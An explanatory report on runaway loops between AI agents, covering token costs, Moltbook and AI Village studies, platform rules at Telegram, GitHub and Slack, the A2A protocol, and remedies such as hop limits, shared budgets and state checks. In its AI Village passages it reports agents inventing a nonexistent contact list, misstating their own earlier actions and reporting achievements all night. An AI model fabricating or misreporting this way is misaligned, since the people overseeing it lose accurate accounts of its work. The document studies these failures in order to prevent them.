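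SoluTerminal has since replaced one kind of conversation between agents with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time use a shared machine. An agent that needs the machine no longer has to message another agent and wait for an answer. The company introduced the lock on 11 November and thinks it is too early to measure the effect.

None of this shows that the agents were in a loop. Much of the 57% may have paid for useful coordination, and the post doesn't separate useful messages from wasted ones. The company asked its own agents to work out where the money had gone. It also has a reason to publicise the problem, because it makes an app for running many agents at once. One company's results over eight days can't establish what is typical.

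Large token totals are a poor guide to cost. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept an agent busy for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used about two-thirds of the tokens. That is three times as many as in Mumega's loop, but many helpers with long histories can use that much without triggering one another in a circle. The title of an earlier post in the same series gives 79.8 million tokens for the agent's median run, of which 97% were cheaper rereads of cached text.

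The bill depends heavily on how much of the text is cached. If new text costs $5 per million tokens, Mumega's 1.19 billion tokens would cost about $6,000 with no caching. If 97% of them were cache reads at a tenth of that price, they would cost about $760. Which estimate is closer can't be determined from Mumega's total alone.

A large bill isn't evidence of a loop, although stories about enormous bills from looping agents are popular. In Lichtenberg (2026), *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, describes an agent that wasted $1,000 in tokens in one weekend. The account is first-hand, but it concerns one agent and a fairly modest sum, which Jenkins called "not that much", though annoying for a single weekend.

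*Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a far larger sum. Amazon spent $1.8 million on having Claude do routine coding work, and nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day, or what roughly 920 developers would spend at the average rate Anthropic gives for its coding agent. A company of Amazon's size could run up such a bill without any agent triggering another.

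## Agents of different owners on open platforms

SoluTerminal could trace 57% of its spending to messages between agents because it owned all the agents and had their logs. When agents belong to different people, each owner has logs only for their own agents.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's email agents are stuck exchanging thanks. Each owner's log shows a correspondent who writes often and politely, and an agent that answers each message once. If the loop costs $100 a day, each company sees a bill for about $50. Each owner can limit their own agent, but neither can set a limit on the whole exchange, and neither could have tested the two agents together in advance. Ben's company might switch to a new model, which could change the loop gain even if Ana's side changes nothing.

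Ana's agent may not detect that it is writing to a program. An absence notice is easy to recognise because its wording never changes, and a responder that follows the standard adds the Auto-Submitted header. An LLM agent writes a new message each time, possibly from its owner's address, and the result can read like a person's email. Email also has no equivalent of Wikipedia's public bot approvals, which let an operator look up who runs another bot.

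### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents belonging to many different people. The agents post in topic communities and comment on one another's posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covers 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments by 175,036 agents over 61 days. Researchers found that most comments received no reply. This suggests that LLM agents don't usually get stuck in loops when they meet strangers' agents, since such loops would produce many very long reply chains.

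The table compares Ayan's study with Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), and *Form Without Function* (2026) by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues. Reciprocity is the share of links from one agent to another that the second agent ever returned.

| Study | Period covered | Comments that answered a post, not another comment | Reciprocity |
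|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | About 93% | 19.7% |
| Li | 14 days | 93.8% | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | All of them in 85.6% of threads | 3.3% |
| Ayan | 61 days | 93.4% | 2.7% |

Holtz's figures also give a rough loop gain of 0.07 for conversations within a thread, since each comment received 0.07 replies on average. A comment and all the replies below it therefore averaged 1/(1 − 0.07), or about 1.08 comments. At that rate, the roughly 107,000 direct comments on posts would lead to two or three comments at the fifth level and probably none at the sixth. The deepest chain Holtz found had five levels.

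Later studies found longer chains, up to 7 levels in Ayan's data and 47 in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. The difference may come partly from how they collected comments, since Moltbook returns only about 100 per request and Zerhoudi and colleagues went back to 7,243 busy posts to retrieve the full threads. A gain of 0.07 would practically never produce 47 levels, so at least one thread contained a sustained exchange, or one agent repeatedly answering itself. But even the deepest chain was far shorter than an unbroken loop could have produced. Two agents that each woke every half hour and always replied would add 96 levels a day, or more than 3,800 in 40 days.

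Reciprocity can reveal two agents that kept answering each other under separate posts, which thread depth cannot show. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms, well above most of those for Moltbook. Holtz's higher figure for Moltbook comes from the first few days, when only about 6,000 agents were active, and includes replies to comments as well as posts. A single returned comment makes a link reciprocal, so long exchanges must have been rarer than reciprocal links. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined the 30 pairs of agents with the most interactions, where a lasting loop should be easiest to spot, and found that most were one-way.

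*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared groups of three users on Moltbook and Reddit. Most patterns of interaction were more common on Reddit. The main exception was one user commenting on two others who did not reply to that user or to each other.

### Copies and token posts

Much of the text on Moltbook was duplicated. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others, and seven texts made up 16.1% of all messages. *Agents in the Wild* reports that 51.2% of comments were exact copies and that one text appeared 10,637 times.

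Copies are weak evidence of a loop because a program can post the same text thousands of times without receiving a reply. Several of the most copied messages in Holtz's data advertised cryptocurrencies. Besides exact copies, Holtz found phrases repeated over and over, and could not tell whether these were deliberate spam or a model breaking down. In either case, a single program could have produced them on its own.

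Ayan found that 62.8% of posts were short pieces of code or commands for creating and claiming cryptocurrency tokens, not attempts at conversation. Only 8.2% of these received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language. The overall figure of 72% of posts without comments therefore makes the agents seem less responsive than they were. But with the token posts separated out, reciprocity among the remaining agents was still about 2.7%, so there was little two-way conversation.

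The studies reach different conclusions about how relevant the comments were, but their results are compatible, because a comment can be on topic without supporting or disputing anything in the post. Ayan measured how similar comments and posts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most similar, and found an average of 0.182 for real pairs and 0.117 for random ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a model trained to recognise arguments, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases.

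### Why the threads stayed short

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, the program whose heartbeat wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, an owner connects such an agent to Moltbook by installing a set of instructions. Each time it checks the site, the agent downloads a list of steps and follows them. It looks through the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops.

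These runs start on a timer rather than in response to a reply, and the agent usually looks at other agents' new posts instead of returning to its own. In threads that received comments, 91.4% of authors never commented again, so usually no feedback loop ran through the author, whatever the other agents did.

The median time to a first comment in this study was 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this speed to automated responders that are always on. Ordinary heartbeats could also explain some of it. If 15,000 agents each wake every half hour at different moments, about eight wake every second, and one of them may find a new post almost immediately.

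The list of steps strongly affected what the agents did. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step, and a redesign of the list after 1 March halved the number of posts per day. The site's operators don't run the agents, but they can change a file that many agents follow. An instruction to answer every reply might therefore raise the loop gain for thousands of owners' agents at once.

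Moltbook is good evidence that bringing many LLM agents together doesn't by itself produce endless conversations, but much weaker evidence about agents that wake whenever a message arrives, as Ana's and Ben's do.

### How much people directed

Nobody knows what share of Moltbook's activity came from agents acting without specific instructions from a person. Li estimated it from the timing of posts, assuming that agents post at regular intervals when they run on a timer and at irregular intervals when a person prompts them. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Li classed the 15.3% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

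The 15.3% is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on a perfectly regular timer can still post at irregular intervals. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one waking in ten scores 0.95, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wakings to score below 0.5. Irregular timing also doesn't prove that a person was involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, most of which acted in bursts far too fast for a person.

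Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, which followed a security breach and required agents to log in again. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that agents directed by people returned first. But Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to those agents resuming before people did. The two explanations conflict, so the shutdown doesn't settle whether the method works.

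There is more direct evidence that people had a lot of influence. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news outlet 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Li also traced four of six widely reported storylines, including an invented religion about crustaceans, to probable human involvement.

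In Li's analysis of Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments and posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single script. Their share of all comments on Moltbook is less certain, because Li collected 447,043 comments over two weeks, while Ayan counted 4.4 million on 5 February alone.

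The estimates of loop gain could be too high or too low. Some replies that researchers counted as one agent answering another may have come from people, which would make the true gain lower. Scripts that posted huge numbers of comments unlikely to get an answer would have pulled the average down.

### The AI Village

The AI Village provides a longer record of agents working side by side. AI Digest, the research group that runs it, gives the agents shared goals, a group chat and email. Kozobarich (2026) reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village grew in a little over a year from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight. Because one organisation operates all of them, the Village is better evidence of how agents influence each other than of how separate ownership affects them.

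Before an agent acts, the harness gives it recent chat messages along with its goal and its own notes. One agent's message can therefore redirect all the others. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes AI Digest's account of how an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts while the group was organising an event. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours.

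The same account describes a gaming contest in which agents announced in a group chat which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the chat, agents stayed with the first game they tried, which shows that the chat had changed their choices.

*The Best Lack All Conviction*, a LessWrong post about a day in the Village, describes a smaller case. At 10:29 a.m., Claude Opus 4.5 told the group about a reader's question on its blog. At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took on the question as its own task and announced that it would answer. It wrongly said that it had mentioned the question earlier and that the question was on its own blog. At 10:54, Sonnet reported that it could not find the comment.

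The agents also repeat work because of how their memory works. After 40 actions, an agent must decide what to add to its notes, and it condenses them when they grow too long. An agent may keep a note that a problem is solved but lose the reasons for doubting it. Kozobarich found that agents wrote guides and lists of lessons, failed to consult them, and then learned the same lessons again. More records did not help much, even after the agents could search the Village's history.

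On 3 November 2025, the agents started building a daily puzzle game. According to AI Digest's timeline, they spent most of the next 11 days dealing with deployment and login faults, though a language model wrote that summary and it may contain errors. These cases show agents redirecting one another and repeating work, but not replying to each other endlessly. The Village's fixed hours would also interrupt an overnight exchange like the one between Claudius and Seymour Cash.

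### Telegram's ban and its replacement

The messaging service Telegram long prevented these loops by hiding bots' messages from other bots. A January 2026 copy of Telegram's *Bots FAQ* explains that bots talking to each other could get stuck in "unwelcome loops". The rule worked whatever the bots' owners did, because a bot can't answer a message it never receives.

It also prevented useful work. Telegram's current documentation gives the example of a bot that writes code and asks another to review it. A coordinating bot might also pass parts of an order to specialist bots, or a business's bot might book a reservation through another company's bot.

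Telegram relaxed the ban in its May 2026 update, which The Tech Outlook (2026) reported at the time. Bots still can't see most messages from other bots, but their owners can now switch on a setting that permits it. Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* sets out whose permission is necessary:

| Where the bots communicate | Which bot needs the setting |
|---|---|
| In a group, by direct reply or a command addressed to the bot | Either one |
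| In a group, by any other message | The receiving bot, which must also be an administrator or have its privacy mode off |
| In a private chat | Both |
| Through a business account | The sending bot |

The first row means that a bot can enter a loop even if its owner never chose to let it talk to bots. Suppose Ben has switched the setting on and Ana hasn't. If their bots answer each other with direct replies in a group, each will receive the other's messages.

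Telegram now requires developers to make sure such exchanges end. It recommends ignoring repeated messages, limiting the rate of replies, and setting a maximum depth or time for each conversation. Ignoring repeated messages would stop a loop between two bots that send fixed notices, but could miss one between two LLM agents that phrase each thank-you differently. Limiting the rate of replies only slows a loop. If each bot waits three seconds before replying, the pair can still exchange 28,800 messages a day. Either owner could end the exchange by setting a maximum depth.

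Telegram's older advice, by contrast, is to "respond to all messages that are sent to your bot". Telegram alerts the owners of popular bots when they answer too few private messages. This advice was reasonable when the senders were people. If two owners switch on the new setting and follow it literally, their bots will reply to every message from each other, like Ana's and Ben's absence programs.

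### GitHub's rule about its own token

GitHub hosts software projects and lets developers set up workflows, which are automated jobs that start when something happens in a project. A workflow might tidy the code whenever someone uploads a change and then upload the tidied version. If that upload started the workflow again, and each run changed something, the workflow would keep restarting indefinitely.

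GitHub prevents such loops by tracking which credential a workflow uses. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that events a workflow causes with the project's standard token, GITHUB_TOKEN, normally don't start another workflow. GitHub itself decides whether to start the next workflow, whereas the Auto-Submitted header works only if the next program checks for it.

The drawback is that automated changes may fail to trigger useful workflows. For example, if a workflow uploads a fix with the standard token, the tests that normally run after an upload won't start. If it uses that token to label a bug report, a second workflow that assigns labelled reports to the right team won't start either.

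GitHub has restored some of this. Its documentation from May 2026 lists one exception, for events that explicitly request a workflow. The later version adds another, for pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. When a workflow opens or updates a pull request, GitHub prepares the checks but waits for a person with permission to approve them, so one automated run does not directly start the next.

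A developer can avoid both the block and the approval by using a different token. Review services from different companies can also trigger workflows normally if they use their own app tokens, so GitHub's rule wouldn't stop two of them from triggering each other.

### Flags that identify bots

Slack and Discord label bots and let developers decide what to do with the label. Slack's *bot_message message* describes two fields that identify a message as coming from a bot and show which bot sent it. Discord's *Users Resource* describes a similar field on each account. Because the platform supplies the label, a bot can recognise another owner's bot even if that owner has taken no precautions.

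A community guide, *discord bot best practices*, advises developers to make their bots ignore messages from all bots, including their own. *Was your bot denied for responding to other bots?* collects code for this check in many programming languages, and the JavaScript version is one line. But the check is optional, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* were able to talk to each other on Discord.

An assistant that ignores all bots can't investigate an alert from a monitoring bot or translate another bot's announcement. A developer who wants those functions has to let some bots through, and each exception can make a loop possible again.

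Slack's toolkit includes a filter that discards events caused by the bot itself, but this doesn't stop a loop with someone else's bot. Slack also sends each app at most 30,000 events an hour per workspace, according to Slack's *The Events API*. A loop could deliver eight messages a second to an app without reaching that limit.

The label also has to be right. In *Can the Pipedream Team Resolve the Inaccuracy of the Slackbot's 'is_bot' Parameter*, a user of the automation service Pipedream describes a Slack bot whose replies were marked "false" in the field that identifies bots. The user's workflow treated each reply as a new message from a person and answered it. The account is first-hand, but the bot was triggering itself, so its owner could see the whole loop.

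Detailed public accounts of two companies' LLM bots answering each other are hard to find. The help-desk loop that an Oracle customer described in 2019 is a clearer example of two systems with different owners, although both followed fixed rules. The lack of accounts doesn't show that such loops are rare, because each company would have only its own half of the conversation and might record the other bot as a persistent customer.

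## Breaking loops that span several agents

For Ana's and Ben's email agents to keep thanking each other, a message has to arrive, the harness has to start a run, the model has to write a reply, and the mail system has to deliver it. Each of these remedies breaks one link in such a loop:

| Remedy | Link it cuts | What it needs to know | Loops it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of machine origin | From a message to a run | Whether a program wrote the message | Reply loops | Useful messages between agents carry the same mark |
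| Hop count | From one run to the next | How many messages led to this one | Reply loops | An agent drops or resets the count |
| Shared budget | From a run to the model | What the whole conversation has spent | Any loop whose agents all draw on the budget | Companies can't check each other's spending |
| Detection of repeated states | From one round to the next | The state of the shared work | Reply and correction loops | The state changes without progress |
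| Growing random delay | From a trigger to an immediate action | How often the agent has already tried | Agents competing for one resource | Agents with conflicting orders only slow down |
| Lock or single owner | From an agent to a shared object | Which agent may change the object | Correction loops | Agents wait for one another |
| Referral to a person | From a stuck run to the next | Who has the authority to decide | Any | Nobody answers |

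### Marks, hop counts and budgets

Email's rule against answering automatic mail would block most useful messages between LLM agents, but a more specific label could help. If Ana's agent marked its answer about the invoice "no reply needed", Ben's harness could file it without starting a run, and the agents would never start thanking each other. As with a stop word, though, Ana's agent often can't tell whether the task is finished when it sends the answer.

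A hop count requires less judgement. The first message is numbered 1, each reply is numbered one higher than the message it answers, and a harness doesn't start a run for a message whose number has reached the limit. Unlike a mail server's hop count, this number has to pass from a message to its reply. If an agent leaves it out of a reply, the count starts again.

A hop count limits the length of a chain but not the number of branches. If four assistants each reply to all, every message triggers three more, and a limit of 20 hops permits about 1.7 billion messages.

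A shared budget covers all the branches if the agents draw on a single allowance. If an agent with 80,000 tokens left starts three others and tells each that it can use 80,000, it has authorised 240,000 in total. It should divide the 80,000 among them or have them all draw on the same 80,000.

Hou and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks provide default budgets, pass them along the whole feedback path and warn developers about any cycle that no limit covers. They base this engineering advice on the faults they found in code. No published experiments seem to test how well hop counts or shared budgets stop loops between LLM agents.

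### What the agent protocols carry

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents that may have different owners. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a message has an ID, a role and some content. It can also have a conversation ID, a task ID, references to other tasks, a list of extensions and free-form metadata. It has no field for a hop count, a mark of machine origin or a shared budget. The two standard parameters sent with a request give only the protocol version and the extensions in use. This describes version 1.0, which MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list as the supported version in November 2026.

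The role field is "user" for any message from the client, the side that makes requests, and "agent" for any message from the server, the side that answers them. It is easy to mistake for a sign of whether a person or an agent wrote the message, but if Ben's agent is the client, its messages have the role "user" even though no person wrote them.

One A2A rule would stop some thank-you loops. A task accepts no more messages after it ends, whether by completion, failure, cancellation or rejection. If Ben's agent sends its thanks to the completed invoice task, Ana's server returns an error. But if the agent leaves out the task ID and includes only the conversation ID, the server may open a new task. If it leaves out both IDs, the server may start a new conversation.

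Developers can add the missing fields. Google's *A2A Extensions* explains that anyone can define and publish an extension, and mentions one for tracing. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* documents a field called callDepth, which records how deeply agents have called one another. The software checks it against a limit for each agent. AgentNet's *A2A Protocol*, a vendor's product page, describes a limit of five hops, a budget that shrinks with each delegation and an ID for the whole chain. These additions work only among agents whose software supports them.

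Call depth also differs from the number of messages. If Ana's agent calls Ben's, gets an answer and calls again, the depth is one both times. Mumega's supervisor could have assigned all 88 of its steps without going any deeper.

A chain of agents may also cross from one protocol to another. An internet draft by Foroughi groups A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which developers mostly use to connect agents to tools. A tool can have an agent behind it, so a hop count that starts in A2A would have to carry over into MCP and back.

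### Growing random delays

Doubling the delay before each notice nearly stops a loop, while a fixed delay only slows it. Suppose Ana's absence program waits 30 seconds before its first notice to Ben, 60 before its second, 120 before its third and so on, while Ben's program still answers within 30 seconds. In two weeks they exchange about 30 notices, instead of 40,000 with a fixed 30-second delay. Ana's program can do this alone and only needs to count its notices to Ben. But a real question from Ben might also wait days for a reply.

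Randomness helps with a different problem, in which agents interfere with each other by acting at the same moment. In the telephone livelock that Zave describes, the two Call ASAP timers kept expiring at the same time. With random timers, one phone would soon have acted before the other.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this with LLM agents and the dining philosophers puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with a fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. When copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved simultaneously and couldn't communicate, 90% of trials ended in deadlock.

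Three changes each reduced this to zero in 20 trials:

- The prompt told the agents to wait a turn or two at random before reaching for a fork.
- The prompt told even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents with the left.
- The agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move.

A single round of messages made almost no difference, and agents still deadlocked in 86.7% of trials. Each change was tested in only 20 trials, so the true deadlock rate after each change could still be as high as 16%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13% of trials, which suggests that much of the deadlock came from identical models making the same choice.

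The experiment measured deadlock, so it is evidence about agents competing for a resource, not about endless conversations. Random delays would do little to stop two agents that keep thanking each other, because they aren't competing for anything. The delays also wouldn't reconcile the two currency scripts.

### Locks, owners and a fixed order

Locks matter mainly where agents share data they can overwrite. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) ran six small groups of agents for 100 sessions each and looked for cases where one agent changed a value that another had already read. Five groups shared no changeable data and had no such conflicts. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor edited a common workspace, and conflicts occurred in 90 of its 100 sessions. This rate comes from one model and one framework.

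Developers often have to add such protection themselves. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent may write to shared text. The software described in the paper checks versions instead of locking the text. If two agents read the same version and both try to change it, the second has to read the text again before making its change.

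A lock prevents simultaneous changes but doesn't settle disagreements. The currency scripts could take turns holding the lock and still overwrite each other forever. Making one script the owner of the field would end that loop, because the other could only request changes.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured several remedies for conflicts over shared objects. They built ten pairs of tasks that were certain to interfere with each other, gave each pair to two agents, and ran every pair ten times with each method. With no coordination, only 13% of the runs produced a correct result. The other methods all did much better on correctness, but their costs differed:

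| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04 times as fast | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Restarting an agent after a conflict | 0.93 times as fast | 0.95 restarts per run and 1.83 times the tokens |
| Fixed order with notices | 1.4 times as fast | An agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 runs |

Locks worked badly because the agents read widely at the start and then held their locks for the rest of the task, which can take minutes. Restarting an agent discarded all its work, including the parts the conflict didn't affect.

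The third method, the researchers' own, ranks the agents before they start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the lower-ranked agent gets a notice and decides what to repair. Notices never go the other way, so the two can't keep triggering each other. In one run, an agent that had copied a faulty software version took 6.4 seconds to correct its copy after the notice, compared with about 29 seconds when it had to start again. The method used only 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents one after the other.

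This is the best measured remedy for loops through shared objects, but every agent has to act through the same software, which is unlikely when the agents belong to different companies. A fixed order would also end the currency scripts' loop by letting the lower-ranked script write last, but it would not show which currency was right.

### Comparing the state instead of the messages

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests several ways to detect an agent that is repeating itself. The software can hash the agent's recent actions and their results and look for matches. It can also convert recent actions into vectors and intervene if the similarity between two consecutive vectors exceeds 0.95. This is engineering advice for a single agent, with no measurements of how well it works.

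Hashing messages is a poor way to detect loops between LLM agents, because changing one word changes the hash. A similarity score catches some rewordings, but it can also flag messages that make progress and miss ones that don't. "Could we meet on Tuesday at three?" and "Could we meet on Tuesday at four?" are almost identical, although the second is a new proposal. If agents exchange a farewell and then a poem about farewells, the two messages may score as quite different even though neither gets any work done.

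It works better to compare the things that the conversation is supposed to change, such as files, tickets, calendar entries and open tasks. However Ana's and Ben's agents phrase their thanks, the invoice stays paid and no task is open. A short algorithm can check this:

```
seen = { hash(state) }
repeat:
    let the agents take one round
    h = hash(state)
    if h is in seen: stop and report
    add h to seen
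```

For the three networks in a ring, the state is the list of routes in use. The algorithm stops at the last row of the cycle because that row matches an earlier one. With the currency scripts, it stops as soon as the field returns to euros.

Whether a check for repeated states detects a loop depends on what the developer counts as state. If the state includes the time of the latest check, as in the file that Ash updated, it will never repeat. Including unrelated changes causes the same problem, which is how the Wikipedia studies could miss two bots undoing each other's edits to one link on a busy page. If the state includes too little, real progress will look like a repeat.

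A repeated state isn't proof of a livelock either. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) counts a repeating cycle as a true livelock only if the programs can't escape it even when each keeps getting its turn. LLM agents may act differently the second time, because their histories have grown and their output varies. Two scheduling assistants may also repeat themselves while waiting for a colleague to answer, or return to Tuesday after finding that Thursday doesn't work. A developer could therefore allow two or three repeats before stopping the exchange.

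When the agents have different owners, Ana's company can't hash Ben's calendar, but both companies can hash the invitation their agents are exchanging. Only one company has to run the check to end the loop. The Agentic AI Foundation shows that an A2A client can also list the tasks still running in a conversation, though only those it has permission to see.

### When the state never repeats

Lyu and colleagues give a simple example of a loop that the algorithm would miss. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. Each acts again whenever the other's number changes. If both numbers start at 16, the first agent sets *x* to 8, the second sets *y* to 4, the first sets *x* to 2, and so on. Every state is new, so the algorithm never stops them. Either agent alone would finish in one step, and if the two ran in a fixed order, each would act once.

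Agents can be stuck in a loop without returning to an earlier state. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that robots can keep dodging each other "without ever revisiting previous states". The two booksellers' prices never repeated while they were climbing. In the AI Village, agents spent days looking for a contact list that didn't exist. During the search, one of them changed the state by creating an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed.

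A progress test deals with this by tracking a number that should fall, such as the count of open questions. Suppose *m* questions are open at the start, and the harness stops the conversation if *k* messages pass without the count reaching a new low. The count can reach a new low at most *m* times, so the conversation can't exceed *m* × *k* messages. This limit holds however the agents word their messages, and even if they keep adding questions.

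The number should come from the calendar or the ticket system, not from the agents. Claudius and Seymour Cash, for example, reported one achievement after another all night.

### Two assistants arrange a meeting

Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with the delivery date 03-07-2026, which the buyer's agent reads as 7 March and the supplier's as 3 July. The same confusion could put two mail assistants in a loop. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents agree to hold a meeting between their companies on 03-07. Ana's agent sends an invitation for 7 March, Ben's agent corrects it to 3 July, and Ana's agent corrects it back, while both keep confirming that they mean 03-07.

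The exchange starts at 5 p.m. on Friday, and each reply takes a minute. By 9 a.m. on Monday, the agents have sent 3,840 messages.

Suppose each message is 300 tokens long, and before writing it, the model reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and calendar data plus the earlier messages. Message *k* then uses 2,000 + 300*k* tokens, and *n* messages use 2,000*n* + 150*n*(*n* + 1). If the harness keeps only the latest 50 messages, usage levels off at 17,300 tokens per message, and the loop uses about 66 million tokens over the weekend.

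Now suppose the companies agree on three limits:

- The hop limit is 20 messages.
- The shared budget is 80,000 tokens, and neither harness starts a reply that would exceed it.
- The progress test stops the agents after four messages without a new low. There are six things to settle: the date, the length, the agenda, the video link and who will attend from each company.

| Limits in use | Most messages | Most tokens |
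|---|---|---|
| None, for one weekend | 3,840 | 66 million |
| Hop limit only | 20 | 103,000 |
| Shared budget only | 17 | 79,900 |
| Progress test only | 24 | 138,000 |
| All three | 17 | 79,900 |

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the worst-case cost falls from about $330 to 40 cents. The progress test has the loosest limit in the table but would probably trigger first. If the first six messages settle everything except the date, it stops the agents after the tenth, when they have used 36,500 tokens. A check for repeated states would also catch this loop, because the invitation keeps returning to 7 March.

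The token budget is the hardest of the three to enforce. Each company can count the messages itself, but it has to trust the other's figure for tokens.

### What the limits cost

Any limit will stop some exchanges that would have ended well. If 2% of ordinary meetings take more than 17 messages to arrange, a 17-message limit will interrupt the scheduling of 20 meetings a month at a company that sets up 1,000. An interruption can also leave work half done, with a meeting in one calendar but not in the other.

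These interruptions encourage people to raise the limits. If the agent that starts a conversation sets the hop limit, its developer may raise it to 1,000 after a few complaints. On the assumptions above, that would allow almost 17 million tokens. The receiving harness can protect its owner by applying its own limit if it is lower.

Restarts are harder to prevent. An agent whose conversation has been cut off still has to arrange a meeting, so it may write again. Under A2A, it can leave out the conversation ID, and a count tied to that ID then starts from zero. If the agents restart every time they reach the limit of 17 messages, the loop continues, and they can hold 225 conversations over the weekend and use 18 million tokens. That is less than the 66 million they would use with no limits, because their histories stay short.

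Ana's company can close this gap by counting all messages to and from Ben's company, whatever conversation they belong to. A limit of 40 a day would allow two or three attempts at the meeting, but it would also block other business between the two companies on a busy day. To avoid that, the company might count messages separately for each calendar event or invoice, provided that the agents can't get around the limit by creating new ones.

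### Asking a person

A harness that stops a conversation still has to do something with the unfinished task. Of the remedies here, only passing the task to a person can resolve conflicting orders, since the agents' owners can change those orders. In Anthropic's backend experiment, some of the truces ended with the agents asking for a human.

A2A has two states for pausing a task, one for when the server needs more input and one for when it needs authorisation. A request for input may not reach a person, because the client supplies the input and may be another agent. If Ana's server requests the correct date, Ben's agent can reply "03-07" and the loop continues.

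According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a request for authorisation passes up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. But the A2A specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If Ana approves one more attempt to arrange the meeting, her agent might treat that as approval for every later attempt.

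The person also needs the power to stop the agents. Reid and colleagues report that in the AI Village, people repeatedly told the agents that the contact list didn't exist, but the search ended only when a person stepped in after four days. Referrals need to be rare, because people who get one for every small delay will start approving them without reading them.

Ana and Ben may not see a referral before Monday. The delay does little harm if both harnesses keep the task paused and ignore further messages about it, because a paused task uses no tokens. The referral should include the two conflicting calendar entries, so that Ana can see the problem and reply with the name of the month without reading the whole exchange.
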